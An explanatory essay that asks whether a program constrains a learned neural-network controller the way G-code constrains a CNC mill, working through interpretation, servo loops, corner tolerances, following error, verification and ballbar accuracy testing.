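# Does a program constrain a learned controller the way G-code constrains a mill?

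## What a program, a controller and a guarantee are

A milling machine cuts metal, plastic or wood with a rotating tool. On a computer numerically controlled (CNC) mill, a written program, usually in a text language called G-code, controls the motors that move the machine. A machine shop can measure how closely the tool followed the programmed path, and on a machine in good order the error is small. A growing number of machines run on learned controllers, which a computer fits to data instead of a person writing them line by line. Whether a program can constrain such a controller the way G-code constrains a mill depends a good deal on what we mean by a program, a controller and a guarantee.

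### A mill and three lines of G-code

A mill holds its cutting tool in a spinning shaft called a spindle. It moves the tool relative to the workpiece along three perpendicular axes, X, Y and Z. On an upright mill, X and Y are horizontal and Z is vertical. Each axis has a driving device in place of the handwheel on an older machine, according to *CNC Programming and Industrial Robotics*, an Indian online engineering course from NPTEL.

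The program is plain text. Each line consists of "words", and a word is a letter followed by a number, according to the manual of LinuxCNC, free software that turns an ordinary computer into a CNC controller. A fragment might look like this:

```
G21 G90
G0 X0 Y0
G1 X30 Y40 F100
```

The first line sets the units to millimetres and specifies that coordinates are positions measured from the origin, not steps from the tool's current position. The second sends the tool to X 0, Y 0 as fast as the machine allows. The third moves it from there in a straight line to X 30, Y 40 at 100 millimetres a minute.

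That last move is 50 millimetres long, so it takes 30 seconds, plus a little for speeding up and slowing down. The X axis travels 30 millimetres and the Y axis 40, so to arrive together they have to run at different speeds, 60 and 80 millimetres a minute. LinuxCNC calls this coordinated linear motion, in which each axis has completed the same fraction of its distance at every moment. Halfway through, the tool should be at X 15, Y 20, which anyone can work out by hand from the program's text.

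No line sets Z, and an axis that a line leaves out keeps its old value. If the tip is five millimetres above the metal, the machine will carry out the program exactly as written without cutting anything.

It helps to distinguish four things. The *part wanted* is what the customer ordered, say a plate with a groove in it, and a drawing gives its dimensions and the deviations the customer will accept. The *program* is the text that a person, or more often design software, produced in the expectation that the motion it specifies would yield that part. The *controller* turns the text and the machine's own measurements into signals to the motors. The *plant*, the control engineer's word for the physical system under control, is the axes with their motors and screws, which have mass and friction and meet resistance from the metal. A groove can come out wrong through a fault in any of the four,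 including the first, because customers sometimes order a part that isn't what they need.

### The loop inside the controller

A CNC controller both interprets the program and moves the axes. Its interpreter, a fixed piece of software, translates the program into defined actions. *The NIST RS274NGC Interpreter* (Kramer, Proctor and Messina, 2000) describes one that turns each piece of code into calls to a set list of machining functions. The controller uses these calls to compute set-points, which specify where each axis should be at each instant. It then powers the motors to move the axes there and, as IEEE's *Machine Control* explains, reads the encoders, sensors that report actual position, to confirm that each axis is following.

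The second job is feedback control. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, a chapter summary from Åström and Murray's textbook, defines feedback as two or more systems connected so that each influences the other. For example, a room's temperature determines whether a thermostat turns on the heater, and the heater changes the room's temperature. Engineers call the loop closed when the connections form a cycle and open when that cycle is broken.

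In a mill the loop that does this is called the servo loop. A comparator sets what the motor is doing against what it should be doing, and an amplifier drives the motor so as to shrink the difference, in the account that Machine Design's *Introduction to closed-loop control* gives. The simplest version fits on one line:

speed command = k × (commanded position − measured position)

Suppose k is 20 per second, a round number for illustration, and the X axis should be at 15.00 millimetres. If the encoder reads 14.95, the loop commands 1 millimetre a second forwards, and if it reads 15.02, the loop commands 0.4 millimetres a second backwards. Practical loops usually add a term that removes lasting errors and another that anticipates the next error from the error's rate of change. Feedback also has drawbacks. According to FBSwiki, a badly designed loop can make a system unstable, and sensor noise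 passes through the loop into the motion.

That rule does not include the numbers 30 and 40 or any description of the groove. The mill uses the same rule, with the same k, for every part it cuts.

### Policies and neural networks

A rule of this kind is called a *policy*. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) gives the standard definition, a function from each state the system can be in to an available action. For the servo loop, the state is a pair of positions and the action is a speed. For a robot arm, the state might be a camera image and a set of joint angles, and the action a push at each joint. No engineer can write the arm's rule on one line, so people fit it to data. The result is a learned policy, today nearly always a neural network.

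A neural network is a long piece of arithmetic arranged in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by stored numbers called weights, adds the results together with some further constants, and passes the sums on. Between layers comes a simple bend, most often the rectified linear unit or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, use a toy example small enough to do by hand:

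f(x) = ReLU(2x − 1) + 3

In the function 3 + ReLU(2x − 1), an input of 0 makes the bracket −1, which the ReLU turns into 0, so the output is 3. An input of 2 makes the bracket 3, so the output is 6. The graph is flat up to x = 1/2 and then rises. Networks get their flexibility from combining thousands or billions of such bends.

The bends in ReLU functions can also produce sharp rules. Gross shows that for whole numbers, ReLU(x − 2) − ReLU(x − 3) equals 1 when x is 3 or more and 0 otherwise. Two units can therefore express "if there are at least three litres of fuel left", and a third can combine that condition with another.

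A training procedure called gradient descent, rather than a person, usually sets the weights. It starts from arbitrary values and repeatedly adjusts each weight in the direction that improves a score. In reinforcement learning, the score is a reward that the policy collects by acting.

### The weights are a program too

A trained neural network has a program, just as a mill does. People often say that only the mill has one, and this mistake causes a lot of confusion. When training ends, the network's weights are a file of fixed numbers. As Atkinson (2024) notes in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, the weights and the architecture (the number of layers, their widths and how they are connected) together "fully specify" the network's behaviour on every possible input. A computer executes them as literally as a mill's controller executes G-code. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues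 (2025) report in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that researchers commonly see networks as "programs that emerge from data via training".

The weight file contains no statement of intended behaviour that a person can read. A machinist can compare `G1 X30 Y40` with the drawing and notice that the 40 should have been a 45, but nobody can check a page of weights this way. *Weight Space Representation Learning with Neural Fields* (Yang, Salzmann and Süsstrunk, 2025) summarises the traditional view that weights are opaque byproducts of optimisation, which encode a function but are hard to interpret.

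In *Spec2Weights*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write the weights of 15 small networks directly from plain-language descriptions, without training. They could certify 12 of them on every input in a stated range. One of these gives the day of the week for a date. The model had written one of its constants as 4 instead of 5, so every answer was off by a day. Nothing in the file of 19,207 weights marks the 4 as a mistake. It was one only because people already knew what a calendar is and had said they wanted the network to follow it. The corrected network is right for every date from 1600 to 2399. For dates outside those years, it still returns a weekday, without any warning.

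So a network can be exact, and its developers can prove it, if somebody has separately written down what it should compute. Such a description is easy to write for a calendar, though Bhattacharjee and colleagues remark that an ordinary program is simpler for a stand-alone rule. No such description exists for "pick up the cup without spilling it", which is the sort of task people use learning for.

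The comparison with G-code also pairs the wrong things. G-code lists positions to visit, in order. It contains no instruction for a tool that has drifted 0.05 millimetres off the line, because the servo loop corrects that. A policy covers such cases but doesn't list positions to visit. A learned controller therefore corresponds to the mill's servo loop, and its weights correspond to the loop's constant k. The weights determine what the network does, just as k determines how the servo loop responds, but neither fact guarantees much. The mill's guarantee comes from the G-code, which separately specifies where the axes should be, so anyone can compare that with where they went.

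A reward records something of what the designers wanted, but training only pushes the total reward up. Gross points out that a reward can penalise a robot's collisions, but this only trades them off against progress and cannot enforce a limit on how often they happen.

### Specifications, tests, measurements and proofs

A *specification* is a statement of what a system must do, precise enough that someone can check the system against it. "The kettle switches off within five seconds of boiling" is a specification, but "The kettle is safe" is too vague to check until someone defines "safe".

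There are several ways to check. *Testing* tries some cases, such as boiling the kettle twenty times to see whether it switches off. *Measurement* puts a number on a physical event. A stopwatch reading of 3.2 seconds, give or take a tenth, describes this kettle on this occasion. *Proof* covers every case. A stairway lamp with a switch at each end of the stairs has four combinations of switch positions, and someone who has worked out from the wiring diagram what the lamp does in all four has checked the diagram completely.

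The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote in 1972 that testing can reveal bugs but never their absence. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* notes that if the number of inputs is finite, testing all of them proves there are no bugs. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did this for a network that performs 8-bit arithmetic, running all 327,680 inputs in 4.5 seconds. A controller that takes in camera images has too many possible inputs to test this way, so its verifiers have to reason about whole regions of inputs together.

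A policy can also score well on a test and still violate a safety requirement. In one of Gross's experiments, a language model edited a policy's weights until the policy agreed with the best known action in 98.4% of the recorded states. The edited policy violated the safety requirement, which concerned a fuel reserve. A model checker, a program that calculates the probability of meeting a requirement across all the states the policy can reach, caught the failure, and one more round of edits repaired it. But the model checker worked on a description of the environment that people had written. Unlike a measurement of the real system, a proof of this kind applies only to the description.

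An *open-loop property*, unlike a closed-loop one, concerns only the controller's output for given inputs. An example is that the thermostat switches the heater on whenever the reading is below 18 degrees, which one can check on a workbench with no heater attached. Cordeiro and colleagues give the general form as "for every input x that meets condition P, the output meets condition Q". Someone still has to write P, and Cordeiro and colleagues observe that for most networks there is no precise mathematical definition of the inputs the network will actually receive.

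A *closed-loop property* concerns controller and plant running together over time: "the room stays above 17 degrees all winter." Now the heater's power counts, and so do the windows and the weather. Li and colleagues write the system as

next state = f(current state, π(current state))

where π is the policy and f describes how the plant responds. To prove anything about where this leads, one needs f. A thermostat that switches correctly every single time will still leave a tent freezing in January.

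### The three questions

Any claim that a program or a proof constrains a machine depends on three conditions. The program, or the specification used in its place, must describe what people want. The controller must carry it out. The model of the physical world must also be good enough, because both the program and any proof about the controller rely on assumptions about things such as the height of the tool above the metal.

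Software engineers make a similar division. Teaching slides from the University of Waterloo present a reference model that Pamela Zave, Michael Jackson and two colleagues published in 2000. It separates requirements, which concern the world, from specifications and programs, and uses domain knowledge to connect them. In this model, the requirement holds if the domain knowledge is true and the system meets its specification. If the domain knowledge is false, software without faults can still miss the requirement.

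*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) applies much the same scheme to AI systems. It defines a quantitative safety guarantee as one that needs a safety specification, a world model that describes the system's surroundings, and a verifier that checks whether the system meets the specification with respect to that model. The verifier has to assume that the specification and the world model are correct. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists systems guaranteed to meet their specification among its research directions. It describes sound abstractions of physical laws, which are one way to build the world model, as still challenging to construct.

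## How a mill turns G-code into motion

The program below cuts a square groove, 40 millimetres on a side with one rounded corner, and a hole in the middle of the square. It uses the same 3-millimetre cutter for both.

```
N10 G21 G90 G17 G54
N20 G64 P0.05
N30 T1 M6 G43 H1
N40 S4000 M3 F300
N50 G0 X0 Y0
N60 Z5
N70 G1 Z-1
N80 X40
N90 Y30
N100 G3 X30 Y40 I-10 J0
N110 G1 X0
N120 Y0
N130 G0 Z5
N140 G81 X20 Y20 Z-6 R1
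N150 M2
```

Lines N10 to N40 prepare the machine. They select millimetres, absolute coordinates, the horizontal plane for arcs and a stored origin called G54. They also set a tolerance for corners, fit tool 1, start the spindle and set the feed rate, the tool's speed while cutting, to 300 millimetres a minute. N50 and N60 bring the tool to a point 5 millimetres above the metal. N70 lowers it 1 millimetre into the metal, and N80 to N120 trace the outline. N130 lifts the tool, N140 drills the hole and N150 ends the program.

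N80 contains only `X40`, with no motion command. Most G-code commands are modal, meaning they stay in force until another from the same group replaces them, so N80 is a straight cutting move because N70 was one. This saves typing but makes editing riskier. If someone deletes the `G1` from N70, the line is still legal, but the G0 from N50 is now in force, and the machine drives the tool into the metal at full speed. Kramer and colleagues expect no cutting during a G0 move, but their interpreter doesn't prevent it.

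### What the interpreter accepts

Kramer and colleagues wrote their interpreter at NIST, the US standards institute, for a dialect of G-code called RS274/NGC. The interpreter handles one line at a time. It reads the whole line and stores its meaning, then executes it by changing its own settings or calling functions.

A legal line has an optional slash, an optional line number, then any number of words, comments and parameter settings, which store a number for later use. Anything the grammar doesn't explicitly allow is an error. Kramer and colleagues print a session in which the user types `g1 x asim[0.5]`, a misspelling of the arcsine function `asin`. The interpreter returns the message "Unknown word starting with a" and makes no function call. It would reject the same line from design software or a language model.

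The language has only 52 G codes and 14 M codes, and the M codes switch things like the spindle and the coolant. The manual states what each code does and when using it is an error. Two codes from the same modal group, such as the codes for inches and millimetres, can't appear on the same line. The order of words on a line doesn't matter, because the machine follows a fixed list of 21 steps when it executes the line. Line N30, for example, always selects the tool, then changes it, then applies its length.

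The interpreter checks N100 more strictly than the other moves. The line gives the arc's end point, (30, 40), and its centre, 10 millimetres to the left of the start. The start and end must be equally far from the centre, and the interpreter rejects the line if the two distances differ by more than 0.002 millimetres. Typing `Y41` instead of `Y40` makes the distances 10 and 11 millimetres, so the machine stops with an error. The check also catches a mistake two lines earlier. If N80 contained `X45`, the arc would start at (45, 30) and its end would be 11.2 millimetres from the centre instead of 10.

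The interpreter has no such check for the hole's position. If N140 had `Y25` instead of `Y20`, the line would still be valid, because the program gives the position only once and the interpreter doesn't have the drawing to compare it with.

### From text to function calls

The interpreter's output is a series of calls to canonical machining functions, which Proctor, Kramer and Michaloski (1997), in *Canonical Machining Commands*, designed so that each produces a single tool motion or a single logical action. The NIST interpreter uses 36 of them. The cutting and drilling lines of the example turn into these calls:

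```
N70   STRAIGHT_FEED(0, 0, -1)
N80   STRAIGHT_FEED(40, 0, -1)
N90   STRAIGHT_FEED(40, 30, -1)
N100  ARC_FEED(30, 40, 30, 30, 1, -1)
N110  STRAIGHT_FEED(0, 40, -1)
N120  STRAIGHT_FEED(0, 0, -1)
N130  STRAIGHT_TRAVERSE(0, 0, 5)
N140  STRAIGHT_TRAVERSE(20, 20, 5)
      STRAIGHT_TRAVERSE(20, 20, 1)
      STRAIGHT_FEED(20, 20, -6)
      STRAIGHT_TRAVERSE(20, 20, 5)
```

A "feed" is a move at cutting speed, and a "traverse" is a fast move through air. Every call includes a full set of coordinates, so a reader no longer has to remember which command is active or what Z was last set to. In the arc call, the first two numbers are the end point, the next two are the centre, the 1 means counterclockwise, and the last number is the height.

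N140 is a canned cycle, a single command for a routine series of moves. The interpreter turns it into four calls: go across to the hole, come down quickly to 1 millimetre above the metal, drill, and pull out. It also turns off corner rounding before such a cycle and turns it back on afterwards.

The interpreter keeps a model of the machine with about 100 entries, including the tool's position. Kramer and colleagues explain that it mostly updates this model as if its calls had their intended effects. After N80, it records X as 40 whether or not the table has moved. The layers below are responsible for checking the table's movement.

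### From function calls to set-points

The canonical functions are defined as if the machine reached every speed instantly, which, Proctor and colleagues write, "obviously does not correspond with reality". Real axes have mass and need time to speed up, so a G-code program "can never be fully obeyed", according to LinuxCNC's *User Concepts*. A program called the trajectory planner plans motion that follows the path as closely as the machine's speed and acceleration limits allow. Those limits are set in the machine's configuration file, not in the G-code.

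LinuxCNC applies a simple rule: the machine never moves so fast that it couldn't stop by the end of the current move. To reach a speed F and stop again takes a distance of

d = F² / A

where A is half the acceleration in the configuration file. Suppose the file allows 200 millimetres per second squared, so that A is 100. The program's feed rate is 5 millimetres a second, which makes d a quarter of a millimetre. A 40-millimetre side, started and finished at rest, then takes 8.05 seconds instead of 8. At ten times the feed rate, d grows a hundredfold to 25 millimetres, and the tool would spend most of each side speeding up or slowing down.

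The planner's motion still has to become numbers for each axis. This step, called interpolation, yields the set-points. For N100, ignoring changes of speed, the set-points t seconds into the arc are

X = 30 + 10 cos(t/2)
Y = 30 + 10 sin(t/2)

with the angle in radians. The arc is 15.7 millimetres long and takes 3.14 seconds. Halfway through, both axes should be at 37.07. UC Davis' *Computer numerical control algorithms* (2021), a set of lecture slides, puts the interval between comparisons of the measured position with a reference point at about a millisecond. At that rate the arc consists of some 3,100 set-points, each 0.005 millimetres from the next. From there on the servo loop does the work, with errors of its own from friction, lag and heat.

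Lines and arcs are enough to describe this part completely. But design software has to approximate the curved surface of a mould with many short moves, so the program departs slightly from the drawing before the mill starts. Accurate approximation makes programs very long. Kramer and colleagues consider moves of 0.1 millimetres at 1,000 millimetres a minute, which means a mill executes 2,000 lines in 12 seconds. LinuxCNC has added commands for smooth curves called splines, and it can merge short moves that lie almost in a straight line.

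### Going round a corner

The path turns through a right angle at (40, 0), where N80 meets N90. To follow it exactly without stopping, the tool would have to change direction instantly, which would take infinite acceleration. It must either stop or round off the corner, and G-code lets the programmer choose which.

In exact stop mode (G61.1), the machine stops at the end of every move. In exact path mode (G61), it follows the path as closely as it can and slows or stops only where it must. At (40, 30), where the straight line runs smoothly into the arc, the tool stops under G61.1 but keeps moving under G61. During a stop, the cutter keeps turning against the same spot, and according to LinuxCNC, full stops can damage the part or the tool.

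G64 keeps the tool moving through corners, which rounds them. The NIST interpreter had this mode in 2000, but no function for setting how much rounding to allow. LinuxCNC sets that limit with the P word. `G64 P0.05` is a command to keep the tool moving, but slow it enough at corners to keep its path within 0.05 millimetres of the programmed one.

The geometry is easy if the rounding is a circular arc that touches both lines. An arc of radius r has its centre at a distance r from each line, and therefore r√2 from the corner. The arc itself is r closer to the corner than its centre is, so it misses the corner by

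r√2 − r = r(√2 − 1) ≈ 0.414 r

A tolerance of 0.05 millimetres therefore allows a radius of about 0.12 millimetres. Moving round an arc of radius r at speed v requires an acceleration of v²/r, so the limit on acceleration also limits the speed. The table uses the same limit as before, 100 millimetres per second squared.

| Tolerance (mm) | Largest radius (mm) | Top speed round the corner (mm/min) |
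|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.024 | 93 |
| 0.05 | 0.121 | 208 |
| 0.10 | 0.241 | 295 |
| 0.50 | 1.207 | 659 |

With P0.05 the tool has to slow from 300 to about 208 millimetres a minute. With a tolerance of 0.1 millimetres it would hardly have to slow.

An older LinuxCNC reference measures the tolerance from the end point of the move, here the corner, as the table does. The contour error, the distance to the nearest point of the programmed path, is smaller. The middle of the 0.12-millimetre arc, for example, is only 0.035 millimetres from either line. Either way, the program contains a number for how far the planned path may stray, and anyone can check the plan against it. This check does not cover the tool's actual path, because the servo loop adds its error afterwards.

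The tolerance is optional. LinuxCNC starts up in G64 without one, which keeps the best possible speed "no matter how far away from the programmed point you end up", according to its reference. In the forum thread *Understanding G64 behavior*, the user funkenjaeger found that some corners were severely rounded and fixed this by adding one line at the start of the program.

Another user, in *Help taming G64 (exact stop). Wildly inaccurate parts right now* (2020), reported paths several millimetres off at 200 millimetres a minute or less. Corner rounding at that speed can't be the whole explanation, because at the user's stated X and Y acceleration of 1,000 millimetres per second squared, the machine needs only about 0.01 millimetres to stop. Rounding on fast G0 moves could produce an error of several millimetres, and so could a fault somewhere else.

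### What the text leaves open

The groove's position on the table depends on the G54 origin as well as the program. `X0 Y0` means that origin, which the operator sets for each job, usually by touching the tool to the workpiece. LinuxCNC keeps the stored origin when the computer shuts down. If the next operator clamps a new piece somewhere else and forgets to reset the origin, the mill cuts the correct shape in the wrong place. An attacker could deliberately cause the same error without changing the program.

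Depth depends on another stored number, the length of tool 1, which `G43 H1` looks up in a table. If the table gives 50 millimetres and the real tool is 52 millimetres long, the mill cuts the groove 3 millimetres deep instead of 1. The sample table from Kramer and colleagues mixes inches and millimetres, and they leave the user to make sure the units match.

Settings left over from an earlier job can also change what a program does. N150 resets nine settings, including the choice of origin and the spindle, but not the units of length. If the previous job used inches and this program lacked its `G21`, `X40` would mean 40 inches, a little over a metre. LinuxCNC therefore advises programmers to begin each file with every setting it needs.

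Some programs also calculate positions instead of listing them as plain numbers. RS274/NGC has 5,400 numbered parameters, and the word `X[#1+2]` sets X to the value of parameter 1 plus 2. A program can set these parameters from measurements. Kramer and colleagues give a 35-line program that finds the centre of a hole by moving a probe until it touches the sides, then calculating from the recorded positions. The probe's path depends on where the hole is, so nobody can work it out from the program's text.

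Present-day LinuxCNC adds branches, loops, subroutines and commands that wait for an outside signal. It also reserves the codes M101 to M199 for commands that users define, so the language manual can't describe what those codes do.

The operator can also affect how the program runs. A feed override switch scales the programmed speed by a percentage, and another switch makes the machine skip every line that starts with a slash. The interpreter cannot read the position of either switch. Changing the speed does not change the path in exact path mode, and under `G64 P0.05` the path stays within the set tolerance. Under plain `G64`, a faster tool rounds corners more.

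Finally, the same text can mean different things on different machines. Kramer and colleagues warn that a program for one maker's mill probably won't run on another's. If the mill refuses the program, the operator at least knows there is a problem, but a code that runs with a different meaning gives no warning. In current LinuxCNC, G61 is exact path mode, but the older LinuxCNC's *Common User Concepts* defines it as an exact stop after every move. G61 also means exact stop on machines from Tormach, an American manufacturer. On those machines, a separate code, M59, can set smoothing that applies even in exact stop mode and may take the tool up to a millimetre off the path.

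The checks also vary. If the two distances in N100 differed by 0.008 millimetres, the NIST interpreter would reject the line, while the older LinuxCNC reference allows a difference of 0.01 millimetres for an arc of this size.

### Running a program without the machine

Because the canonical functions are a fixed list, a programmer can replace the code that carries them out without changing the interpreter. Proctor and colleagues wrote three versions of that code. One moves a real machine, another prints each call as a line of text, and the third draws the toolpath on a screen. All three use the same interpreter, so an office computer with the same stored data as the mill interprets a program exactly as the mill would. When Kramer and colleagues ran two test programs on a Sun workstation and a PC, each program's output was byte-for-byte identical on both machines.

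A trial run of this kind finds every line that the interpreter would reject, before the mill cuts any metal. If the programmer has the interpreter adjust the path for the cutter's radius, the trial run also finds inside corners too tight for the tool. The picture of the path helps people spot mistakes that the interpreter accepts, such as a missing minus sign that sends one side of the square the wrong way. They can also spot a hole 5 millimetres out of place, but only if they compare the picture with the drawing of the part.

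The NIST interpreter doesn't check whether a move runs past the end of an axis or whether a speed is too high. It also doesn't detect when, as Kramer and colleagues put it, "a legal command does something unfortunate, such as machining a fixture". N50 could drive the tool into a clamp, because it sends the tool across the table at full speed, at whatever height the last job left it, and the program contains no information about clamps. A simulator that included the shapes of the clamps and the table would detect the collision, provided that the real clamps were in the same positions as the simulated ones.

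The simulator's default tool table and origins also describe no actual machine. A programmer can load the real files, but if one lists a 52-millimetre tool as 50 millimetres, the simulation will show no error and the mill will cut the groove too deep. The printed calls also leave out acceleration, so the simulated corner at (40, 0) is sharp in every path mode.

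## How closely the mill follows the program

The set-points for the groove's rounded corner are 0.005 millimetres apart, and a moving tool is never at the current set-point. With a simple servo loop, it may trail by 30 set-points, or 0.15 millimetres, which is three times the deviation that `G64 P0.05` allows at a corner. The groove can still come out within a few thousandths of a millimetre of its programmed shape, because the tool can lag behind the current set-point and still be on the programmed path.

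### Following error and contour error

The simple servo loop commands no movement unless there is a position error. To keep moving at a speed v, an axis therefore has to stay behind its commanded position by

following error = v / k

where k is the loop's constant, usually called its gain.

Kollmorgen, which makes motor drives, uses this formula to predict how far behind an axis should be. Its version first subtracts any feedforward, the speed that the controller commands before an error builds up.

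With a gain k of 33.3 per second and no feedforward, a tool fed at 2 metres a minute (33.3 millimetres a second) runs 1 millimetre behind. At half the feed it would run half a millimetre behind, but the delay is 30 milliseconds at any speed.

Now suppose the program calls for a straight line at 45 degrees. Each axis moves at 1.41 metres a minute and lags by 0.707 millimetres. Because the lag is the same in X and Y, the tool stays on the line, 1 millimetre behind its commanded position, and catches up when the command stops at the end. The contour error is therefore zero throughout, even though the following error is 1 millimetre for most of the move. The same holds for a straight line at any angle, as long as both axes have the same gain.

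If the Y axis's gain is 1% lower than the X axis's, Y lags by 0.714 millimetres instead of 0.707. The cut is still straight, but the extra 7 µm of lag shifts it sideways from the line by 7 × 0.707, or about 5 µm. If the tool goes back along the same line, the lags change sign and the cut lies 5 µm to the other side.

On a circle, even matched lags change the shape. With equal gains, the loop always drives the tool straight towards the commanded point, and a tool going round a circle moves along the tangent. The commanded point must therefore lie on that tangent, 1 millimetre ahead of the tool. Together with the centre of the circle, the two points form a right-angled triangle whose longest side is the programmed radius. For a radius of 50 millimetres, the tool's own radius is

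√(50² − 1²) = 49.990 millimetres

so the circle shrinks by 10 µm. Pandilov (2020), in *Optimizing the Contouring Accuracy of CNC Milling Machine*, gives a formula that amounts to nearly the same thing for small lags:

shrinkage ≈ v² / (2Rk²)

where R is the programmed radius. The speed enters as a square. At 4 metres a minute the lag doubles to 2 millimetres, and the shrinkage quadruples to 40 µm.

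The mill follows the program less closely at sharp corners. If the command turned through a right angle at 2 metres a minute without slowing, the Y axis would start moving while the X axis still had a millimetre to go. The tool would cut across the inside of the corner and miss the path by up to 0.37 millimetres. This gives a planner another reason to slow down at corners, in addition to the limit on acceleration.

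Some controllers use this arithmetic to set the feed. Siemens' *Special Functions* (2011), a manual for one of its CNC controllers, describes a function that lets the program set a maximum contour error. The controller then calculates the gain of the axes and limits the speed to keep the error from lag below that maximum. By the formula above, with the same gain, a maximum error of 10 µm on a circle of 10 mm radius would limit the feed to about 0.9 metres a minute. The function also has a minimum feed, to avoid burn marks. It limits only the error from lag, and it relies on the axes behaving as the formula assumes.

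### What the formula leaves out

Pandilov tested that formula on a real mill. The machine traced a circle with a radius of 150 mm at 600 mm a minute, while an instrument between the spindle and the table recorded changes in the radius. At the manufacturer's gain of 28.3 per second, the formula predicts an error of 0.42 µm. The instrument recorded 19.6 µm clockwise and 22.2 µm anticlockwise.

Raising the gain reduced the error, but by far less than the formula would suggest. At a gain of 100 per second, the error was 10.2 µm in both directions, compared with a predicted 0.033 µm. At higher gains the error rose slightly, because too high a gain makes the loop overshoot and oscillate. Pandilov attributes the gap to effects that the formula omits, such as lost motion, where the motor turns a little before the slide moves, and stick-slip, where friction holds the slide until it jerks free.

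Lag becomes the main error again when the gains differ enough. Pandilov set one axis to a gain of 30 and the other to 15, and the circle became an ellipse that was off by 171 µm in one direction and 186 µm in the other. The geometry of the 45-degree line gives 167 µm. (Pandilov's own approximation for unequal gains gives 82, about half of that.)

Much of the remaining error depends on where the machine measures its position. On most mills, a motor turns a long ball screw, and a nut on the screw pushes the slide. The cheaper arrangement has an encoder only on the motor. Heidenhain's *Accuracy of Feed Axes* (2006) points out that this servo loop controls the motor's position, not the slide's, so it cannot correct for unpredictable behavior in the parts between them. The alternative is a linear encoder, which uses a finely ruled scale along the slide itself. Heidenhain sells linear encoders,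 so it has an interest in making motor encoders look bad, but the paper gives figures for each source of error.

| Source of error | Size given by Heidenhain (µm) | Can a linear encoder detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal, when the balls in the nut shift | 1 to 10 | Yes |
| Friction in the guideways | 0.25 to 6 | Yes |
| Stretch of the drive when a 500 kg slide accelerates at 4 m/s² | 10 to 20 | Yes |
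| Warming of the screw during 40 minutes of moves at 10 m/min | More than 110 | Yes |
| Cutting force | No single figure | Only a small part |

The motor encoder detects none of the errors in the table, so the controller can display a following error of zero while the slide is a tenth of a millimetre out of place.

Heat causes the largest error in the table. The screw needs a tight nut to be stiff, and friction from the nut heats the screw. Heidenhain's *Sustained Accuracy in Small and Medium Batch Production* (2017) reports that a steel screw one metre long can grow by 250 µm as it warms from 20 to 45 degrees, a temperature Heidenhain considers entirely typical.

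In the earlier publication, Heidenhain showed the effect on parts. It clamped eight aluminium workpieces to a mill and ran the same six-minute program on them repeatedly, each time a millimetre deeper. The horizontal moves were identical each time, so the left walls of the pockets should have been smooth. Instead they were stepped, most clearly on the workpiece farthest from the screw's fixed end, with a total drift of about 90 µm. The machine settled after about an hour. It began to drift back when idle, and a program with a different average feed would have started another hour of drift. The same program therefore produces slightly different parts depending on what the machine was doing beforehand. With linear encoders, the measured positions showed no drift.

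Even linear encoders on the slides can't detect two more sources of error. One is the machine's geometry. If the X and Y axes are out of square, each axis can travel exactly the right distance but in a slightly wrong direction. An error of 60 µm per metre puts the end of a side of the 40-millimetre groove 2.4 µm from where it should be, and would put the end of a 320-millimetre side 19 µm off.

The other is bending. Cutting forces can reach thousands of newtons, according to Heidenhain, and they deform the whole structure between the workpiece and the tool. The cutter bends too. By the standard beam formula, a solid carbide rod 3 millimetres thick that sticks out 15 millimetres bends by about 9 µm under a sideways force of 20 newtons at its tip. It bends eight times as far if twice the length sticks out. A real cutter bends more than a solid rod because it has grooves along its sides.

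Controllers can correct errors that repeat. LinuxCNC's *The INI File Components* describes a table in which the machine's builder enters the slide's actual position for up to 256 commanded positions on an axis, with separate values for each direction of travel. Someone first has to measure those values with a more accurate instrument. Heidenhain says reversal error is often unstable over long periods, so the shop has to measure it again regularly. Correcting errors caused by heat requires a model of the machine's temperature, which in some recent work is a neural network.

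### Limits that stop the machine

While the program runs, a CNC controller also checks the following error, which is the difference between the commanded and measured positions. In LinuxCNC, if this error exceeds a set limit, the controller sets its outputs to zero and disables the amplifiers that power the motors. The limit can increase with speed, because the measured position lags further behind the commanded one when the machine moves faster.

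In the example above, the limit at 2 metres a minute would have to be more than a millimetre, a hundred times the actual error on the circle. Such a check will stop a jammed axis but won't detect a fault of 50 µm. Siemens' *SINUMERIK ONE Monitoring and compensating* (2023) describes a finer version. The controller calculates the expected following error at each moment, compares it with the measured error, and brakes the axis if the difference falls outside a tolerance band. Siemens' older controller also had a check on the contour error itself, called "contour tunnel monitoring".

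These checks are the closest thing a mill has to a guarantee during the cut. But they all rely on the machine's own measurements, so none of them will detect a warm screw if the motor encoder can't.

### How a shop establishes the tolerance

Measuring the tool's actual motion requires a separate instrument. The usual test is to move the tool in a circle. Gull (1997) explains in *Contouring accuracy assessment of CNC machine tools* that the position, speed and acceleration of the axes change constantly on a circle, so many different faults show up in the measured path.

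The common instrument is a ballbar, a telescopic rod with a ball joint at each end and a sensor inside. One end sits on the table and the other in the spindle. The mill then runs a program for a circle around the table end, and the sensor records every change in the rod's length. Renishaw, which sells ballbars, says in *Ballbar testing in tandem with circle, diamond, square machining tests* that a test takes a few minutes.

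The shape of the trace helps identify the fault. Backlash, which is play in the drive, leaves steps where an axis reverses. Axes that are out of square stretch the circle into an ellipse along a diagonal. Unequal gains do too, but that ellipse switches to the other diagonal when the tool circles in the opposite direction. On most machines several faults overlap, and Renishaw's software estimates how much each contributes.

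The international standard for such tests is ISO 230-4. The first edition, ISO's *Test code for machine tools* (1996), defines three results:

- *Circular deviation* is the smallest gap between two concentric circles that enclose the whole path.
- *Radial deviation* is the distance between the actual path and the programmed circle.
- *Circular hysteresis* is the largest radial difference between a clockwise and an anticlockwise run.

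The current edition, ISO's *Test code for machine tools* (2022), uses the terms circular error and radial error instead and adds tests for machines with rotary axes.

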